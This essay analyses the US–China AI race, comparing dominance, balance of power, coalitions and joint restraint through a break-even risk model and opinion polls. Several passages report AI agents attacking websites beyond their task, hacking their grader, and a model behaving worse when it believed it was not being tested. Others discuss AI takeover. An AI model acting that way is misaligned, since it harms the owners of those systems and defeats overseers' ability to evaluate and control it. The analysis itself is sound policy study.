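Middle powers such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands can't catch up by spending. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that private AI investment in the United States approached $286 billion in 2025, and that five American companies expect capital spending of more than $700 billion in 2026. But some middle powers make things that both the United States and China need. Chatham House, a British think tank, gives the example of ASML's chip-printing machines.

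Forethought advises the middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI is improving quickly, then use it to insist that any superintelligence refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. It also says they should be willing to side with Beijing if Washington denies them its best AI. The threat makes sense for a country with few alternatives. But if they carried it out, China would get the chips that lead-seeking is meant to deny it, and the middle powers might only exchange one dominant partner for another.

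In a LessWrong post, Eva B describes the usual choice for a middle power as the "Vassal's Wager", in which it allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning. Eva B proposes instead that middle powers form a coalition to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

Such a coalition would be hard to hold together, because Washington could offer favours to one member and threaten another. Pax Silica already ties several chip-producing countries to the United States, and the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes an American policy that combines restrictions with investment in allied suppliers. The dependence is also mutual, since ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in California. A ban on new machines would limit future chips but leave existing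 data centres running, so it would work best if imposed years before a crisis made it seem necessary.

Middle powers probably can't stop a superpower by themselves. They could still make a balance or an agreement more likely, for instance by refusing to equip whichever side rejected inspections.

### How the options do on the test

The comparison should also include joint restraint. MIRI argues that a halt wouldn't need every country's consent if the participating countries controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an agreement to past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat. Those alliances could be short-lived. The one between the United States and the Soviet Union ended soon after Germany's defeat, though the danger from superintelligence would remain for as long as people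 knew how to build it.

| Option | Can governments reach it? | Can it last? | How might it turn back into dominance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of sabotage | Probably, since data centres are vulnerable now | Perhaps for some years | One project escapes notice or survives attack |
| Balance of power | It roughly exists already | Yes, unless one side gets a runaway lead | AI research starts to feed on itself |
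| Multinational project | Only if Washington gives up some control while it is ahead | As long as the partners' safeguards work | It starts as limited American dominance and could become complete |
| Middle-power coalition | Doubtful without a superpower's support | As long as the superpowers need what its members make | Its members join one side |
| Joint restraint | Not yet, since neither government has publicly offered limits | Perhaps for years, with inspections | One side cheats, or races after a collapse |

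A balance of power is the best of these options, mainly because nobody has to create it. The options can also support one another. A balance might last long enough for rivals to reach an agreement, and the threat of sabotage might then help to enforce it.

The charge of false binary is strongest against the dominance version of the reply, which requires every third option to fail. On present evidence the balance of power is holding, since leads have lasted months and nobody has pulled away. Supporters can answer that this will change once AI speeds up its own development enough, but that forecast is disputed, and Altman's op-ed didn't argue for it. The choice could become binary only if the forecast is right. The balance would then end, and the remaining ways to interrupt a runaway lead, mainly sabotage and joint restraint, are unreliable.

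The charge mostly fails against the denial version, because people who want only to keep the CCP from dominating never said that the United States had to dominate instead. They can also accept more third options than anyone else, since for them an arrangement fails only if it turns into Chinese dominance. MacAskill's project, for example, would still achieve denial even if it decayed into American hegemony. But accepting so many options makes it harder for them to insist on a large American lead.

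Supporters of the leverage version also want a third option, a settlement, but they disagree with critics about what has to come first. The charge applies to them only if governments could reach a settlement without the lead, or if the lead would prevent one. The lead might prevent some of these options. Under MAIM, a long US lead in automated research would give China a reason for sabotage. In MacAskill's plan, the smaller founding countries could demand kill switches from the United States while it still needed their chips and machines, but it would have little reason to agree if it were two years ahead and had all the chips it wanted.

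## Authoritarian rule weighed against loss of human control

Neither the United States nor China would dominate a world in which people had lost control of AI. The comparative-risk reply omits this outcome because it assumes that whichever government leads will also control the AI it builds. If seeking the lead makes loss of control more likely, it could do more harm than good, even though it makes authoritarian dominance less likely.

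### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, makes this objection to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. His argument has four steps:

1. If the West races to build AGI, China will race too.
2. Both will cut corners on safety in order to win.
3. Somebody will therefore build AGI before anybody knows how to control it.
4. AGI that nobody controls will overthrow the winner's government along with all the others.

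Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes.

He claims that the entente "virtually guarantees" that China will race, which goes beyond the evidence, since it is still unclear how hard Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence. His argument can hold without this claim, though, because competition between American companies might be enough to make them careless.

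He gives more support for the claim that AGI will arrive before anyone can control it. Companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to voice his opinions. He expects the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other tools, and in 2024 he considered research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He also argues against the idea that the companies have a secret plan. A company that might lose the race has good reason to publish any plan that works, because it would be better off if the winner's AGI were under control. But a company that was sure of winning, or had only half a plan, might still keep quiet.

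For the last step he quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that we should at some stage expect thinking machines to take control. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree AI could take over and only predict that they won't lose control of it. That is accurate, but how much it matters who wins depends on how likely the prediction is to come true. It matters a great deal if the winner has a 90 percent chance of keeping control. If the chance is close to zero, the comparative-risk reply has little force, because neither side would be likely to stay in control.

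Bauschard similarly asks Amodei why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. The question is most difficult for people who want outright dominance, because the AI they need, strong enough to overpower every rival, is probably also the hardest kind to control. People who want only a modest lead can stop before AI becomes that powerful.

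Tegmark's alternative is to build only "tool AI", meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. *The Hopium Wars* gives the example of jet engines, whose failure rate has to be below 0.0001 percent per hour. A company that wanted to build AGI would have to offer a similar guarantee. Nobody can do so yet, so the standard would in effect ban AGI until somebody solved the control problem.

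Tegmark thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, without a treaty. That is plausible only if both governments share his opinion of AGI. A government that expects to keep control of AGI sees an ordinary arms race that is worth winning. Tegmark also imagines the two countries "jointly strong-arming" everybody else into adopting them, which would bother many people who object to hegemony.

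### Whether a lead buys time for safety

In January 2026 Amodei responded to this kind of argument, though he didn't name Tegmark. He denied that AI is likely to turn on people by default, and he argued that a lead gives democracies time to be careful.

Pessimists often argue that an AI trained to achieve many different goals will learn to seek power, because power helps with nearly all of them. Amodei replies that this assumes AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a forum post about his essay, objects that pessimists have argued carefully for what Amodei calls a hidden assumption.

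Amodei regards loss of control as a real risk, but not as the probable result. He thinks training can go wrong in so many strange ways that some models may turn out destructive, and that tests may miss it. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could sometimes detect when it was being tested. When researchers altered the internals of a test model to make it believe it wasn't being tested, it behaved worse.

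His second answer is that denying chips to autocracies would slow them down for a few years, and democracies could use that time to build powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. Laws would restrain competition among the democracies' own companies. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also want to extend the American lead to gain more time for managing risks, although they aren't certain that deliberately slowing down would do more good than harm.

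Whether a lead gives the world more time to prepare depends on how the leader gets it. Suppose a country races and reaches dangerous AI 9 months earlier than it otherwise would, 12 months ahead of its rival. If it then waits 6 months while its researchers work on safety, the world still has 3 months less to prepare than if the country hadn't raced. If the lead had come entirely from slowing down the rival, the same wait would have given everybody 6 extra months. Tegmark's objection is therefore strong against the plan Amodei published in 2024, which called for "scaling quickly", and weaker against chip controls on their own.

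Whoever leads in AI must still be willing to use that lead to slow down. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Amodei acknowledges that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In January Amodei called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". By September he was writing that "we must slow the pace". His reasons were that AI was helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents went after targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to hack the program grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more skilled swarm could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

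*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other victims of OpenAI's agents that summer besides Hugging Face. The agents took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board. They pulled US Census data with access keys they had found online. In Australia they entered a closed portal for Medicare statistics and a state government's app for parks. OpenAI has since warned more than 100 organisations about its agents' behaviour.

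These incidents are good evidence for part of Tegmark's argument, because a leading company gave agents a task and they did things it hadn't authorised and would have forbidden. They are much weaker evidence for his last step. Nobody was hurt, the economic damage was minimal, and the agents seem to have been after better scores on their task rather than lasting power. An AI that cheats on a test might seize power if that became the easiest way to cheat, but we can't infer from the incidents how likely that is.

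Amodei reports similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the failures may not be due only to one company's bad habits. In January he had said that a feasible goal for 2026 was to train Claude to almost never go against the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic uses in training. Companies also share many training techniques, so he expects their methods to fail in similar ways, which makes a second American company a poor safeguard against the first one's mistakes.

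The incidents are also evidence about whether a lead makes companies more cautious. American companies were months ahead of Chinese ones when the incidents happened, and they hadn't used that time to make their agents reliable. Afterwards OpenAI paused some of its work and canceled a release, which fits Amodei's account better. It may have found this easier because no Chinese company was about to overtake it. But it used its lead to slow down only after its agents had broken into other people's computers, and with a more capable swarm that could be too late.

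Amodei now wants an extra year or two for safety work. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous AI would behave, which is a sensible reason to want the delay now. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei still asserts, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everybody does their job. Extra time helps only if researchers can solve the problem in that time.

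### A break-even rule

A simple model shows how much extra risk of losing control would be worth accepting. Let *x* be the probability that people lose control of AI, *A* the probability of authoritarian dominance, and *D* the probability of democratic dominance. Loss of control costs 1, authoritarian dominance costs *a*, democratic dominance costs *d*, and every other outcome costs 0. The expected cost of a policy is then *x* + *aA* + *dD*. Lead-seeking (L) beats restraint (R) only if

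x_L − x_R < a(A_R − A_L) + d(D_R − D_L)

The left side is the added risk of losing control that comes from seeking a lead in AI. The right side is the harm that seeking a lead avoids by making authoritarian dominance less likely, adjusted for any change in the chance of democratic dominance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that authoritarian dominance is half as bad as losing control (*a* = 0.5), democratic dominance does no harm (*d* = 0), and lead-seeking cuts the chance of authoritarian dominance from 20 to 10 percent. Lead-seeking can then add at most 5 percentage points of loss-of-control risk before it does more harm than good. If democratic dominance instead does some harm (*d* = 0.1) and lead-seeking raises its probability from 30 to 60 percent, the limit falls by 3 points, to 2.

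The table changes one input at a time, starting from the case with a margin of 2 points.

| Change | Loss-of-control risk that lead-seeking may add |
|---|---|
| None | 2 points |
| Authoritarian dominance costs 0.9 | 6 points |
| Authoritarian dominance costs 0.2 | −1 point |
| Democratic dominance costs 0.2 | −1 point |
| Democratic dominance is a benefit (*d* = −0.1) | 8 points |
| The authoritarian risk falls only from 20% to 15% | −0.5 points |
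| The authoritarian risk falls from 50% to 20% | 12 points |

A negative margin means that lead-seeking has to reduce the risk of losing control to be worthwhile. The margin is negative if *a* is below 0.3 or *d* is above about 0.17, both of which are easy to believe. But a supporter who expects restraint to collapse and the CCP to win as a result can reach a margin of 12 points without unusual assumptions about values.

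A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* thinks the real disagreement is over how likely each outcome is. The commenter puts Amodei's estimate of doom at 5 to 25 percent, and guesses that he thinks permanent authoritarianism is 50 to 75 percent likely if nobody acts to prevent it. People who worry mainly about AI itself tend to think loss of control is much more likely than that, and tyranny less likely. Someone who held both of the estimates attributed to Amodei would naturally seek the lead in AI.

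The same rule applies to the earlier table of four outcomes. With a world nobody dominates scored at 80, the table's scores give *a* = 0.875 and *d* = 0.25. Compared with the alternative that mostly works, lead-seeking is worse if it adds any loss-of-control risk, and it added 15 points. Compared with the alternative that mostly fails, it could add up to 27.5 points before becoming the worse choice, and it added 10.

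The sign of the left side is also uncertain. If a lead gives people extra time and they use it well, seeking a lead makes loss of control less likely, and there may be no trade-off. If Tegmark is right, seeking a lead makes loss of control much more likely. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this difference, and the uncertainty about it is far larger than a margin of 2 points.

The probabilities also depend on one another, because a government can't dominate the world with AI that it doesn't control. There is therefore less to gain by being first when the technology is more dangerous. Suppose that seeking the lead changes the winner from Beijing to Washington in 30 cases out of 100. With *a* at 0.5 and *d* at 0.1, the benefit is 12 points if the winner always keeps control, 6 if it keeps control half the time, and about 1 if it keeps control one time in ten.

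The same rule can help with smaller choices, such as whether the United States should slow down while keeping its chip controls. Parrack argues that the United States would lose little by doing so, because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. The American company could then match the Chinese company's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. ChinaTalk's argument that Chinese developers would have less American work to follow also supports this view.

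Suppose they are right, and slowing down raises the chance of authoritarian dominance only from 10 to 12 percent. With *a* at 0.5 and no change in *D*, slowing down is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of losing control by more than 1 percentage point. That seems a risk worth taking after the events of 2026. But Parrack assumes the safety benefit and examines only the downsides of pacing. He also warns that the lead is largely an illusion if spies can steal the models, which is another reason to use some of it to improve security.

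### Whether a lasting tyranny could be as bad as extinction

A value of 0.5 for *a* may look moderate, but it assumes either that the tyranny would last for nearly all of humanity's future or that the distant future doesn't count for much. Suppose that losing control means extinction, and that humanity would otherwise have *T* good years. A tyranny lasts for *t* years and makes life worth a fraction *v* of what it would be in freedom, and afterwards people recover completely. Then

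*a* = (*t* ÷ *T*) × (1 − *v*)

If *T* is a million years, a thousand-year tyranny in which life is worth nothing gives an *a* of 0.001. A permanent tyranny in which life is worth half as much gives 0.5. If a permanent tyranny made most people's lives worse than not existing, *v* would be negative and the tyranny would be worse than extinction. On a long view, whether tyranny is comparably bad to extinction therefore depends mostly on whether it could ever end.

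In highlights from an early version of a chapter, published by Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan observes that the main totalitarian regimes didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and its Communist Party fell from power in 1991. *Stable totalitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the end of such regimes to outside forces, resistance at home and gradual changes in what their rulers wanted. A world government would have no outside enemies, and AI might help it suppress resistance and prevent its rulers' goals from changing.

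Caplan's finished chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (2008), considers whether a totalitarian government could take over the world and stay in power. Econlib (2008) quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more, which he admits involves a lot of guesswork. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05 percent per decade, but he made the estimate long before today's AI, so it would be a mistake to use it as *A* in the model. The estimate also includes governments that last only a thousand years, which is far from permanent.

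80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons might soon let a totalitarian regime last indefinitely. It ranks the problem below the very worst because such a regime seems less likely than some other global catastrophes, though it describes this judgment as very uncertain. That is a reason to lower *A*, but not to consider a permanent tyranny any less terrible.

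A regime would have to be extremely stable to last a million years. One with a 1 percent chance each year of collapsing or reforming would last about a century on average. With a 0.01 percent chance, it would last about 10,000 years, still only 1 percent of that time. For the regime to last longer, its ruler would need AI that watched everyone, commanded the army, enforced his wishes after his death and never escaped his successors' control.

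So permanent tyranny requires somebody to solve the control problem extremely well. A ruler who failed would eventually lose control too, and his victims would suffer both disasters. Someone who thinks, like Tegmark, that control is very hard should worry less about an everlasting dictatorship than someone who thinks it is fairly easy. This may explain part of the pattern the commenter noticed. It also makes it difficult to hold both fears at full strength, as people sometimes do when they argue that AI is too dangerous for anyone but their own side to build.

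Caplan also argues in his chapter that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily be paving the way for the greater threat of totalitarianism. This is a warning for advocates of restraint, and it raises A_R in the model. Even if the CCP doesn't win, a body with the power to police every data centre might become authoritarian itself. The risk is bigger for a permanent global regulator than for an agreement between two suspicious rivals, because either rival can withdraw.

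### What the model leaves out

The model assigns a harm of 0 to every other outcome, so a peaceful balance of power and a nuclear war over Taiwan count as equally good. If either policy makes war more likely, the harm calculated for that policy needs an additional term for war.

The model also leaves out the harm of delay. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 percent of everyone alive. If AI could have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would cause as many expected deaths as adding 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction, counting only people alive now. The real figure is surely much lower. But on the same assumption, a 20-year halt, which is within the range that MIRI's draft allows for, could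 be equivalent to adding up to 15 percentage points, so advocates of a long halt can't ignore these deaths.

Loss of control is also a single outcome in the model. A network of hijacked computers that people shut down after a month would be a disaster, but it shouldn't count as a 1. A few such disasters might even reduce the final risk by frightening governments into acting, as the incidents of 2026 seem to have frightened Amodei.

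Finally, authoritarian dominance could be followed by loss of control, since the winner would still have to keep its AI under control year after year. *Global catastrophic risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, highlights his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. A dominant CCP that understood the danger might therefore restrain AI companies more firmly than Washington would. If it didn't understand the danger, its officials might be too afraid to report that an AI was misbehaving. In that case, some of the harm from losing control should be counted as part of the harm of authoritarian dominance, and *a* should be higher than the tyranny alone would justify.

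## How values and trust decide the comparison

Two people can agree about how far ahead American AI is, what the CCP has done in Xinjiang and how OpenAI's agents behaved in 2026, and still disagree about whether to seek the lead. Their values may differ, so that they disagree about how bad each outcome would be. They may also differ in whose promises, institutions and forecasts they trust, which matters because much of the comparison concerns things nobody has seen yet.

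Critics may object to American dominance because they distrust the United States, or because they think nobody should hold a decisive advantage, however they use it. One way to tell is to ask whether they would still object if they knew for certain that the United States would treat every other country well. If they would drop the objection, it rests on distrust, and better evidence about American conduct could change their minds. That evidence would not address an objection to anyone holding such power.

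### Disagreements about values

People weigh liberty against survival very differently. Under the earlier break-even rule, this judgement alone could decide whether seeking the lead was worth any extra risk of losing control. People who put survival first can argue that the victims of a tyranny, unlike the dead, may one day overthrow it, and that most people in China would surely refuse a sizeable chance of death in exchange for democracy. But AI could make life under a dictatorship much worse than it is in China today, and someone who expects that may reasonably accept more risk to prevent it.

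People also disagree about whether kind but unaccountable rule is wrong. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time. On this view, a dominant United States would wrong other countries even if it cured their diseases. Someone who cares only about how well people live would see nothing wrong unless those lives got worse.

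Pettit's idea doesn't make the two kinds of dominance equal, though. Voters in the United States, which has about 4 percent of the world's people, could remove a dominant American government, while nobody could vote out the CCP. If all the rich democracies shared control, the share of people living in the controlling countries might rise to about 17 percent, which would still leave more than four-fifths of humanity under a power they couldn't remove.

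Whether those people's consent matters is another dispute about values. Some evidence comes from the Democracy Perception Index, an annual survey by the polling firm Nira Data for the Alliance of Democracies Foundation, which covered more than 94,000 people in 98 countries in 2026. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Survey*, over two-thirds said having democracy in their country was very important. But when asked about democracy's main purpose, people most often named better living standards in 62 percent of countries, and freely choosing the government in only 10 percent.

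Many people might therefore accept a foreign leader who made them much richer, as a lead-then-share strategy assumes. But the survey question was about democracy at home, and people can want their own government to make them prosperous without wanting a foreign government to do it. *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026) reports from the same survey that in 86 of 97 countries, more people opposed than supported US military bases on their soil.

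### Disagreements about trust

Distrust can make every action look like a threat. NIPP expects China to cheat on any AI arms control limits, and claims that this is one reason Beijing favours them. Someone who believes this will see hostility if China refuses to negotiate and a trap if it agrees. Chinese critics can reason the same way, treating an American offer to slow down as a plot and a refusal as proof of ambition. To avoid this, each side would have to decide in advance what the other could do to show good faith. Admitting inspectors would be better evidence than a speech, because a government that planned to cheat would risk being caught.

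Trust in forecasts matters too, since few people can check predictions about AI. Anthropic argues that time to set the terms of the competition is limited. ChinAI argues that the company invokes this urgency strategically, and points out that export controls look worse if AI takes a decade or more to have a major effect. By then the controls may have pushed China into making its own high-end chips and arranging supply chains that future controls can't reach. Two people with the same low opinion of the CCP can therefore disagree about export controls because they trust different forecasters.

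Even your estimate of the current gap between American and Chinese AI depends partly on whose measurements you trust. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from between 12 and 14, while Epoch AI and CAISI find seven or eight. The estimates may be based on different tests. Similarly, someone who relies on V-Dem's scores will worry more about American institutions than someone who relies on Freedom House's.

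### What people think of the two powers

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covers 25 countries, is the most direct evidence of whom the public trusts on AI. According to IT-Online, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and ran separate surveys in the United States. In the median country, 53 percent of people had a lot or some trust in the European Union "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively", compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

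Broader polls have since been much worse for the United States. *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings*, by Ray, Vigers and Ritter, reports that more people approved of China's leadership than of America's in Gallup's 2025 surveys of more than 130 countries. Median approval of US leadership fell from 39 to 31 percent in a year, and approval in Germany fell by 39 points. In NATO countries, approval dropped to 21 percent, according to Gallup's *US Leadership Approval*.

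*Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (Calero, 2026) reports the Democracy Perception Index's scores for each country's image, which are based on responses from 46,600 people in 85 countries. The score for the United States fell from +22 in 2024 to −16 in 2026, below Russia's. China's score also fell, from +14 in 2025 (ScienceBlog, 2025) to +7 in 2026.

The newest of these polls is Pew's survey of 42,151 people in 36 countries from February to May 2026. Schulman, Silver and colleagues (2026), in *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.*, found that people in most of those countries viewed China more favourably than the United States, while only six countries preferred the United States. Pew also asked about foreign policy in 17 middle-income countries, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia.

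| Source and year of survey | What people answered | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | Have at least some trust in it to regulate AI | 37% | 27% |
| Ray and colleagues, 2025 | Approve of its leadership | 31% | 36% |
| Calero, 2026 | Net image, from −100 to +100 | −16 | +7 |
| Schulman and colleagues, 2026 | Its government respects its own people's freedoms | 39% | 26% |
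| The same, 17 middle-income countries | It interferes in other countries' affairs | 75% | 45% |
| The same, 17 middle-income countries | It is a reliable partner | 49% | 69% |
| The same, 17 middle-income countries | It considers the interests of countries like theirs | 42% | 57% |

All the percentages are medians across countries. They suggest that many people think the United States is freer at home but that China behaves better abroad. Supporters of the comparative-risk reply often infer that a government better for its own people will be better for everybody else. People in middle-income countries evidently don't make that inference.

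The American advantage in trust on AI may also be out of date. Pew Research Center found that people who like a country tend to trust it on AI. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In the 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, median favourability towards the United States fell from 48 percent in 2025 to 36 percent in 2026. If Pew repeated the AI question now, it would probably find less trust in the United States.

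### What the polls can't show

None of these polls covered a world in which one country had a decisive advantage in AI. People were judging two powers that other countries can still resist. China may interfere less partly because it has fewer bases and allies.

The question about regulating AI "effectively" is also ambiguous, because the word can refer to competence rather than good intentions. Someone could trust Beijing to control its AI companies because it is authoritarian, and still dread living under its influence.

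Many respondents knew little about AI. In Kenya, 49 percent had heard nothing at all about it, according to Pew Research Center's full results, yet 62 percent trusted the United States to regulate it and 61 percent trusted China. Some Kenyans must have been expressing a general feeling about each country. The medians also give every country the same weight, so Singapore counts as much as India.

A score that moves 38 points in two years is a bad guide to an order that might last for generations. Much of the movement is probably a reaction to Trump, who will leave office, as Xi eventually will. Democracy Without Borders also reports the index's warning that state-controlled media can shape answers. This matters most for the high marks that Chinese citizens give their own political system.

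But the polls are good evidence about consent. They show that the United States doesn't now have the agreement of those who live under its power, and that China mostly doesn't either, which matters to anyone who thinks legitimate power needs that agreement. Ray and colleagues found that more people disapproved than approved of US leadership in 45 percent of countries, and the share was the same for Chinese leadership.

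### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials make their own comparison, in which the United States is the danger. When Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China.

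Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, published an essay the day after Amodei's. He warned that American AI could quickly find weaknesses in China's infrastructure, and that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's "political, institutional, and ideological security". Any government might share the first worry, but the second is largely about keeping the party in power. Chen has some reason for the second worry, because Amodei has said that democracies should try to weaken autocracies from within. This would make an American lead in AI more frightening to Chen, even if it reassured people in Washington.

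According to KPBS, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society thinks the United States and China each mainly want to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over them. She says it is unclear to Beijing what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. This is a fair question about Amodei's plan.

Opinion in China is less uniform than the official reaction suggests. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes Chinese coverage that called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he supports chip controls and had just called the CCP an existential threat. Another widely republished commentary, from April, stressed US Senator Bernie Sanders's fears of human extinction and his interest in a treaty. China's censors let both circulate, so officials apparently don't mind the public reading about these risks,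 though that is little evidence of what the leadership would sign.

### Countries for which both leaders are foreign

Kenyans and Brazilians have no vote in Washington or Beijing. In a Pew Research Center survey, a median of 55 percent trusted their own country to regulate AI, far more than trusted the United States or China. In India the figure was 89 percent. A choice between American and Chinese leadership in AI leaves out the option many of these people would prefer, which is regulation by their own country.

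Where people do choose, they often prefer the power that is further away. Japan, India, South Korea and the Philippines view the United States more favourably than China, while Canada and Mexico view China more favourably than the United States. But Pakistan, Malaysia and Indonesia strongly prefer China. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) found that people in richer countries tend to view China less favourably, with Singapore a clear exception.

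Schulman and colleagues report that 81 percent of Filipinos call the United States a reliable partner and 42 percent say so of China, while in Pakistan the figures are 36 and 84 percent. The Philippines has clashed with Chinese ships over disputed waters, and Pakistan has relied on Chinese loans. People in both countries may be judging correctly from their own experience, because a dominant power could treat the two countries differently. Asking which dominant power would be better for "the world" is therefore misleading unless the question also specifies which countries or people it would be better for.

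Both powers want these countries as customers. In *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily, Wang and Zhang (2026) cite Washington's June order to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models as evidence of its tightening control over AI. But in *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng wants Beijing to use "state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to spread Chinese AI to as many countries as possible. Di speaks only for himself, but his advice shows how countries could come to depend on Chinese AI too.

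Customers have some power while this rivalry lasts. Asia Society reports that Chinese models were four of the six most used in April 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. A country that can switch suppliers has good reason to want the contest to stay close, even if it prefers one side.

### When the speaker profits from the argument

Many people distrust the comparative-risk reply because AI companies make it and gain from it. Current Affairs observes that Amodei gets richer as more people believe his company will shape the human future. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, quoted by Stan, points out that Anthropic competes with the Chinese open models it warns about.

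Military suppliers have used the argument too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, as saying "We have to dominate". Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. While both companies were pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale won one worth $249 million.

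A claim is weaker evidence if the speaker's interests would probably have led them to make it even if it were false. If you think there is a 50 percent chance that a Chinese lead would be disastrous, a warning from an executive whose company sells to the Pentagon should change your estimate very little. An executive who would warn of disaster 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't, should raise your estimate only to 53 percent. A researcher with nothing to gain, who would also give the warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real but only 20 percent of the time if it weren't, should raise it to 82 percent.

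The executive's warning is almost worthless as evidence, but it isn't a reason to dismiss the danger. To refute the premise that an authoritarian leader would use its power very badly, a critic needs evidence about authoritarian leaders. The records of police purchases and detentions in China would be just as informative if Anthropic didn't exist.

A company's interest matters more for claims that only it can check, such as how much its AI speeds up its own research. Interest also affects how often people hear an argument. Twenty companies that all want defence contracts may repeat the same warning, which then sounds like a consensus, though the repetition adds little to what the first company said.

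People are more credible when they argue against their own interest. In his September essay, Amodei asks for limits that would slow his own company, and for chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. The first request is better evidence of what he believes, though a slowdown might also help a leading company stay ahead. The Democracy Perception Index is a clearer case, because the foundation that commissions it had no obvious reason to exaggerate China's popularity. The foundation exists to defend democracy, and its founder, a former NATO secretary general, called the fall in America's image "saddening".

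Critics can have interests too. Nvidia would earn more if Washington let it sell more chips to China, and China's commerce ministry represents the companies that would buy them. Their objections to export controls need the same independent checking as Anthropic's case for the controls.

### Five positions and what should change them

People can reach different conclusions because they have different values or trust different governments, and either difference can be enough on its own.

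| Position | Key value | Key trust judgement | Conclusion | Finding that should change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win outright (Aschenbrenner) | Preventing permanent tyranny justifies great risks | American institutions will hold even with no foreign rival | Seek a decisive advantage | A president uses AI to escape the control of Congress and the courts |
| Lead, then bargain (Anthropic) | Liberty and survival both matter a great deal | Washington and the companies will use a lead to be careful | Get 12 to 24 months ahead, then negotiate | The lead grows and nobody slows down |
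| Restrain together (MIRI) | Survival comes first | Inspections can work between governments that distrust each other | Halt or limit AI development jointly | Trial inspections keep missing hidden data centres |
| Let nobody dominate (many middle powers) | No country should live under a power it can't refuse | Neither Washington's promises nor Beijing's would bind a winner | Keep several suppliers and as much leverage as possible | One power starts to pull away too fast for anyone to balance it |
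| Work with China (Current Affairs) | Conduct abroad matters more than the political system at home | China is more trustworthy abroad than the United States | Stop the race and cooperate | China uses its growing strength to make new demands on other countries |

The last position is furthest from most American opinion. Current Affairs calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor on the global stage". It has a good case that the United States has used force abroad far more often than China this century, and the polls show many people share its distrust of Washington. But its confidence in Beijing, like Aschenbrenner's in Washington, is based on how each country behaved while others could resist it.

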